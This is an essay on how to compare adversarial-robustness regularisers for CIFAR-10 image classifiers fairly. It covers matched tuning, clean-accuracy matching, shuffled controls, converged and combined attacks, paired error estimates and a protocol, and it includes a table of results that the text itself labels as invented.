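In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) listed the settings of 21 adversarial training methods for CIFAR-10. Training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs (passes through the training images), batches held from 32 to 256 images, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, took three values. They then varied settings like these one at a time. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for one network design.

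| Weight decay | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.72% | 50.94% |
| 0.0005 | 52.19% | 53.83% |

At equal weight decay, TRADES leads by about 2 points. If TRADES uses 0.0002 and adversarial training uses 0.0005, adversarial training leads by 1.3 points. Swapping these values gives TRADES a lead of 5.1 points. The first mismatch occurred in published code, where the original TRADES implementation used 0.0002 and a later version of adversarial training used 0.0005. Checking clean accuracy would not have revealed the problem, since it changed by less than half a point for either method.

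Weight averaging, in which the model is tested with a running average of its weights from training, matters as much. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods, mostly forms of adversarial training that need less compute, using the same data and architecture. On CIFAR-10, PGD training scored 44.33% under AutoAttack without averaging and 50.49% with it. NuAT, a single-step method with a consistency regulariser, scored 50.10% with averaging. NuAT would seem 5.8 points better than PGD training if only NuAT used averaging, but it is 0.4 points worse when both do.

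A setting can also help against one kind of attack and hurt against another. Zimmer and Karame (2025) found in *Tuning for Two Adversaries* that lowering the learning rate improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%, while raising it improved robustness to query-based attacks by up to 28%. They attribute this to high learning rates producing smoother models, which are harder to fool directly but more similar to the smooth surrogates that attackers use. If a regulariser needs a lower learning rate than the baseline, the learning rate alone may therefore make the regularised model more resistant to transfer attacks.

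### What to hold equal

Every method should use the same architecture, activation function, training images, augmentation, weight averaging and rule for choosing a checkpoint, as well as the same pretrained starting point and synthetic data, if any. A gradient penalty can fail with ReLU and work with GELU, so a comparison that includes one should either use a smooth activation for every method or run every method with both activations.

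The optimiser is harder to match. Pang and colleagues found that switching adversarial training from gradient descent with momentum to Adam lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 48.51% to 44.04%. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, however, found that strong gradient penalties failed without an adaptive optimiser such as Adam. Using either optimiser for both methods would therefore put one of them at a disadvantage.

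Researchers disagree about whether to train every method with the same settings. Pan and Yao gave every method the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule and label smoothing, and argue that shared settings give no method an advantage. But a shared setting can suit some methods better than others. Liu and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark for aligning its training settings, because this produced models well below the state of the art. For comparing regularisers, it seems better to fix the architecture and data, and tune the optimiser, learning rate and weight decay separately for each method within an equal tuning budget.

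The tuning budget might be 20 trial runs per method. The baseline has no α, so all its trials can be used to tune the other settings. Reports should include how much tuning each method received. For example, *SORA* reports that its baselines used their original authors' settings where these existed, while its own results on several datasets came from first runs.

Equal training length is also ambiguous, because an epoch takes more computation with some methods than with others. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count five passes through the network per batch for their gradient penalty and eight for adversarial training, so 100 epochs of adversarial training take as much computation as 160 with the penalty. Equal epochs are a reasonable default if the report also gives training time.

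### Matching clean accuracy

Raising the regularisation strength α often increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. Two models with different clean accuracy may therefore differ in robustness because of the chosen strengths, not because one method is better. On CIFAR-100, for example, Pan and Yao measured 65.52% clean accuracy and 22.06% accuracy under AutoAttack for GAT, against 50.47% and 26.64% for LIET. LIET's accuracy is 4.6 points higher under attack but 15 points lower on clean data, so neither method is better for every purpose.

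The most informative approach is to train each method at several regularisation strengths and plot robust accuracy against clean accuracy. If one method's curve lies above the other's throughout, that method is better whatever clean accuracy the user requires. If the curves cross, the better method depends on the clean accuracy required.

If an evaluator has tested only a few regularisation strengths, they can interpolate between them to compare models at the same clean accuracy. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report a gradient-penalised model with 77.78% clean and 51.58% robust accuracy, and a more strongly penalised one with 76.28% and 52.48%. A straight line between them gives about 51.9% robust accuracy at 77.20%, the clean accuracy of their adversarially trained model. That model has 56.12% robust accuracy, so the gap is 4.2 points, compared with 4.5 if the first gradient-penalised model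 is used directly. The match is imperfect because they made the second model by training the first for another 30 epochs, so the two differ in training length as well as penalty strength.

An option that takes less computation is to set a minimum clean accuracy and choose each method's most robust setting that meets it. The evaluator should measure clean accuracy on images kept out of training. *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (2020) describes tuning every model to 90% clean accuracy on the training images, but models matched this way can still differ in accuracy on new images if one regulariser reduces overfitting more than another.

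### Control regularisers

A regulariser can help for reasons unrelated to the idea behind it. A control tests for this by keeping the form of the added term but removing the information it is supposed to supply. *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes three controls for the brain-guided networks. Two used targets from a predictor trained on mismatched images and brain responses, and the third used random noise. Shao and colleagues report that the robustness gains disappeared under these controls. But in the mouse-cortex experiments, a shuffled target kept about half the gain, so each new regulariser needs its own control.

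For a similarity regulariser, the shuffling should reassign whole images, so that the target for images 1 and 2 becomes, for example, the original target for images 7 and 4. Shuffling the individual similarities could create targets that no network can satisfy. If images 1 and 2 have a cosine similarity of 0.95, and so do 2 and 3, then the similarity between 1 and 3 must be at least 0.80, but the shuffled target for that pair might be 0. The control should also have its own search over α, since a meaningless target may interfere more with classification at the same strength.

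A gradient penalty has no target to shuffle, so one useful control is a baseline with the same total computation. At two passes per batch, this means training the baseline 2.5 times as long. For adversarial training, replacing the PGD perturbations with random ones of the same size shows how much of the gain comes from noise alone.

### Equal attacks or converged attacks

*Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2021) divides the error in a robustness score into three parts. The first arises because a norm budget only approximates the set of changes that people wouldn't notice. The second arises because the attack maximises a loss such as cross-entropy instead of the classification error, and the third because the search may not find the highest loss. As an example of the second, some failed perturbations on one adversarially trained network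 raised the loss as much as successful ones, because they spread probability over several wrong classes. A shared norm and budget define the scope of the comparison, but shared attack settings don't equalise the second and third errors across models.

Equal settings do let other researchers reproduce the evaluation and compare its results with published scores, and they ensure that no model is attacked with more effort than another. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to work without adjustment partly because even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines had evaluated their defences poorly.

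The reason to run attacks to convergence is that robustness is a worst-case property. Carlini and colleagues point out that few realistic attackers could compute 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. An evaluator can run AutoAttack on every model as a common reference, then attack each one until the stopping rule is met. The ranking should use the stronger attack results.

A strong attack with too large a perturbation budget may leave too little difference between models' scores to rank them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that replacing FGSM and PGD with AutoAttack lowered the average robustness score of a large collection of models from 0.20 to 0.04. The rankings before and after the change had a correlation of 0.64. The paper sees the lower scores as a sign that AutoAttack doesn't suit its benchmark. A smaller budget would be a better remedy, because it could separate the weaker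 models without relying on attacks that miss adversarial examples.

### Combining attacks image by image

Suppose two attacks each run on the same ten images, with the same norm and budget.

| | First attack breaks | Second attack breaks | Separate scores | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Images 1–5 | Images 4–9 | 50% and 40% | 10% |
| Model B | Images 1–7 | Images 1–7 | 30% and 30% | 30% |

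On this evidence, B is more robust than A, because an attacker can choose the better attack for each image. Images 8, 9 and 10 survive both attacks on B, but only image 10 survives both on A. Ranking the models by their average score (45% for A, 30% for B) or by their lower score (40% for A, 30% for B) would put A first.

Let s(i, a) be 1 if the model still classifies image i correctly under attack a, and 0 otherwise. The score to report is

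joint robust accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ minₐ s(i, a)

and not the lowest average, minₐ (1/n) Σᵢ s(i, a). Carlini and colleagues note that the two are often close in practice. They are close when one attack dominates the others, which an evaluator can't assume when the attacks use different losses and sources of information.

The joint score counts any perturbation within the stated norm and budget, whether it came from a white-box, transfer, query-based or band-limited attack. Attacks in another norm and common corruptions need separate scores because they can exceed that budget. Pooling ℓ∞ and ℓ2 results would measure robustness to an attacker who can use either norm, which is a different threat model.

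### Paired differences and seeds

The same record of results shows how precisely the test images measure a difference. Suppose that, of 1,000 images, 410 survive on both models, 90 only on the first, 60 only on the second and 440 on neither. The scores are 50% and 47%. With b = 90 and c = 60, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √149.1 / 1000 = 0.0122

or 1.2 points. Treating the scores as if they came from separate sets of images gives

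√(0.50 × 0.50/1000 + 0.47 × 0.53/1000) = 0.0223

or 2.2 points. The 95% interval for the 3-point lead runs from 0.6 to 5.4 points with pairing, and from −1.4 to 7.4 without it. Pairing helps because the other 850 images had the same outcome on both models, so their difficulty cancels out.

This calculation covers one trained model per method. Training again from another random seed would give different models. If each method has five seeds whose scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between the two averages has a standard error from training of

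1.5 × √(2/5) = 0.95 points

Combining both sources of error gives √(1.22² + 0.95²) = 1.55 points, which widens the interval to roughly 0 to 6 points. This slightly overestimates the error from the images, since averaging over seeds also removes some of it. Testing more images reduces only the 1.22-point term, so an evaluator with a large test set may still need more seeds.

An alternative is to bootstrap, which means redrawing the seeds and images at random with replacement, recomputing the difference, and repeating this thousands of times. Shao and colleagues used five seeds and bootstrapped intervals. With so few seeds, these intervals tend to be too narrow.

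Averages can also hide failed runs. Pan and Yao report 32.46% under AutoAttack for ELLE on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points over three seeds. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce those figures, and no run would be close to the average. If a method fails in one run out of five, the chance of seeing no failures is 51% with three seeds and 11% with ten. Reports should therefore list the result of every run.

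### The protocol

1. State the norm, the budgets, and the attacker's goal and knowledge. Decide how large a difference would matter, and set aside the held-out attacks.
2. Divide the images into training, tuning and test sets. Keep the test images out of every choice about the models.
3. Train the baseline, the regularisers and the controls with equal tuning budgets. Choose α on the tuning images, then train each chosen setting with at least five seeds.
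4. Measure clean accuracy, and check that accuracy under attack falls as the budget grows and reaches zero at a very large one.
5. Run AutoAttack on every model. Then adapt and strengthen the white-box attacks until each model meets the stopping rule.
6. Fill in the transfer matrix, with every model as both surrogate and target.
7. Run query-based attacks on the images that still survive.
8. Run band-limited attacks, using bands and budgets fixed in advance.
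9. Run the held-out attacks. If they break many new images, return to step 5 and improve the attacks, but leave the models alone.
10. Check every saved perturbation against the budget. Compute the joint scores and the paired differences, and publish them with the code, the weights and the result for each image.

If a held-out attack has prompted changes to the other attacks, it still counts towards the joint score, but a later version of the regulariser will need new held-out attacks.

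Carlini and colleagues recommend that the published table show a few different attacks, each carefully tuned, rather than a long list of similar ones. They also advise reporting an earlier defence's accuracy under later attacks. If a defence was originally reported at 99% accuracy and a better attack lowered it to 80%, the comparison should use 80%.

### An invented set of results

The table shows results the protocol might produce for a gradient penalty, a similarity regulariser and adversarial training. **All the figures are invented.** They represent average accuracies over five seeds on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and every method had to keep at least 85% clean accuracy. The attacks use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 unless otherwise noted in the table.

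| Test | Baseline | Gradient penalty | Similarity | Shuffled similarity | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94% | 85% | 91% | 91% | 85% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0% | 47% | 5% | 4% | 50% |
| White-box, converged | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 46% |
| Transfer from the baseline | 6% | 80% | 61% | 38% | 83% |
| Transfer from all surrogates | 5% | 62% | 14% | 9% | 69% |
| Square Attack | 2% | 49% | 9% | 6% | 54% |
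| Low-frequency PGD | 3% | 45% | 2% | 2% | 56% |
| Held-out attack | 0% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 47% |
| Joint score, 8/255 | 0% | 38% | 0% | 0% | 45% |
| Joint score, 2/255 | 10% | 73% | 32% | 21% | 75% |
| Joint score, ℓ2 budget of 0.5 | 0% | 62% | 7% | 4% | 59% |

The model trained with the similarity regulariser has 61% accuracy against perturbations generated on the baseline, but 0% under converged white-box attacks. Adversarial examples therefore exist within the budget for every test image, and the baseline's perturbations usually fail to find them. Attacks using the model's own gradients succeed, so this isn't gradient masking. Adding surrogates trained with the same regulariser lowers the accuracy under transfer attacks to 14%. The 61% figure would be relevant only to an attacker who couldn't obtain such a surrogate.

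At 2/255, the similarity regulariser raises the joint score from 10% to 32%. The shuffled control reaches 21%, so half of the 22-point gain doesn't depend on the correct similarities.

The gradient penalty trails adversarial training by 3 points under the short PGD attack, but by 7 points in the joint score. Its joint score is also 2 points below its white-box result, which means other attacks broke about 20 images that the white-box attacks did not. The evaluator should find out which attacks broke these images, and restart PGD on the remaining images from perturbations similar to those that succeeded. A few images broken only by other attacks are not a concern, but a few hundred would suggest masking.

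Suppose that, in a typical pair of runs at 8/255, the adversarially trained model alone classifies 140 images correctly under attack, and the gradient-penalty model alone classifies 70. The 7-point lead for adversarial training has a standard error of 1.4 points from sampling images, or 1.7 with the seed variation assumed earlier, so it is clear. If the counts at 2/255 are 60 and 40, the 2-point lead has a standard error of about 1.4 points, including seed variation, and is too small to show which model is more robust.

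The gradient penalty leads by 3 points in ℓ2, but with counts of 90 and 60, the interval reaches zero, as worked out above. Even a clear lead in ℓ2 wouldn't cancel the deficit in ℓ∞, and an average of the two scores wouldn't measure robustness to either threat.

Other patterns call for different responses.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Query-based or transfer attacks break many images that white-box attacks missed | Gradient masking | Adapt the white-box attack and treat the joint score as a loose upper bound |
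| Accuracy stays high at a very large budget | The attack is failing | Repair the attack before reporting any score |
| The regulariser and its shuffled control score alike | The gain doesn't depend on the target's content | Withdraw the proposed explanation, though the gain may be real |
| The gain appears only against high-frequency perturbations | Lower sensitivity to fine detail | Report each band and make no general claim |
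| A held-out attack with the same budget breaks many new images on one model | Overfitting to the earlier attacks | Strengthen the attacks on every model |

### When computing time is short

Training often takes longer than the attacks. Pan and Yao needed 7,027 seconds for one CIFAR-10 run of PGD training with weight averaging. Six settings with five seeds each would take 30 runs, or about 59 hours. Trying each setting with one seed and then training the best with four more takes ten runs, or about 20 hours. A single seed may be unlucky or unstable, so it is worth repeating the two leading settings before choosing.

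Running the fastest attacks first also saves time. In the invented table, ten steps of PGD are enough to show that the baseline has no robustness at 8/255. On the adversarially trained model, 46% of the images survive the white-box attacks, so attacking only those with 100,000 queries each takes 46 million queries instead of 100 million.

If the report makes no claim about frequency, the corruption tests can be omitted and the band-limited tests reduced to one low-frequency attack, which still serves as a check on PGD. Extra norms can also be omitted if the report limits its claims to the norms tested. Halving the test set to 500 images raises the paired standard error in the earlier example from 1.2 to 1.7 points, which is acceptable when the expected difference is large.

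A reduced comparison should still tune the baseline, use more than one attack loss and record the result for each image, because otherwise the ranking may be wrong. It also needs a shuffled control if the claim is about what the target contains. If even this takes too much compute, comparing two regularisers properly is more useful than comparing six with a short PGD attack.
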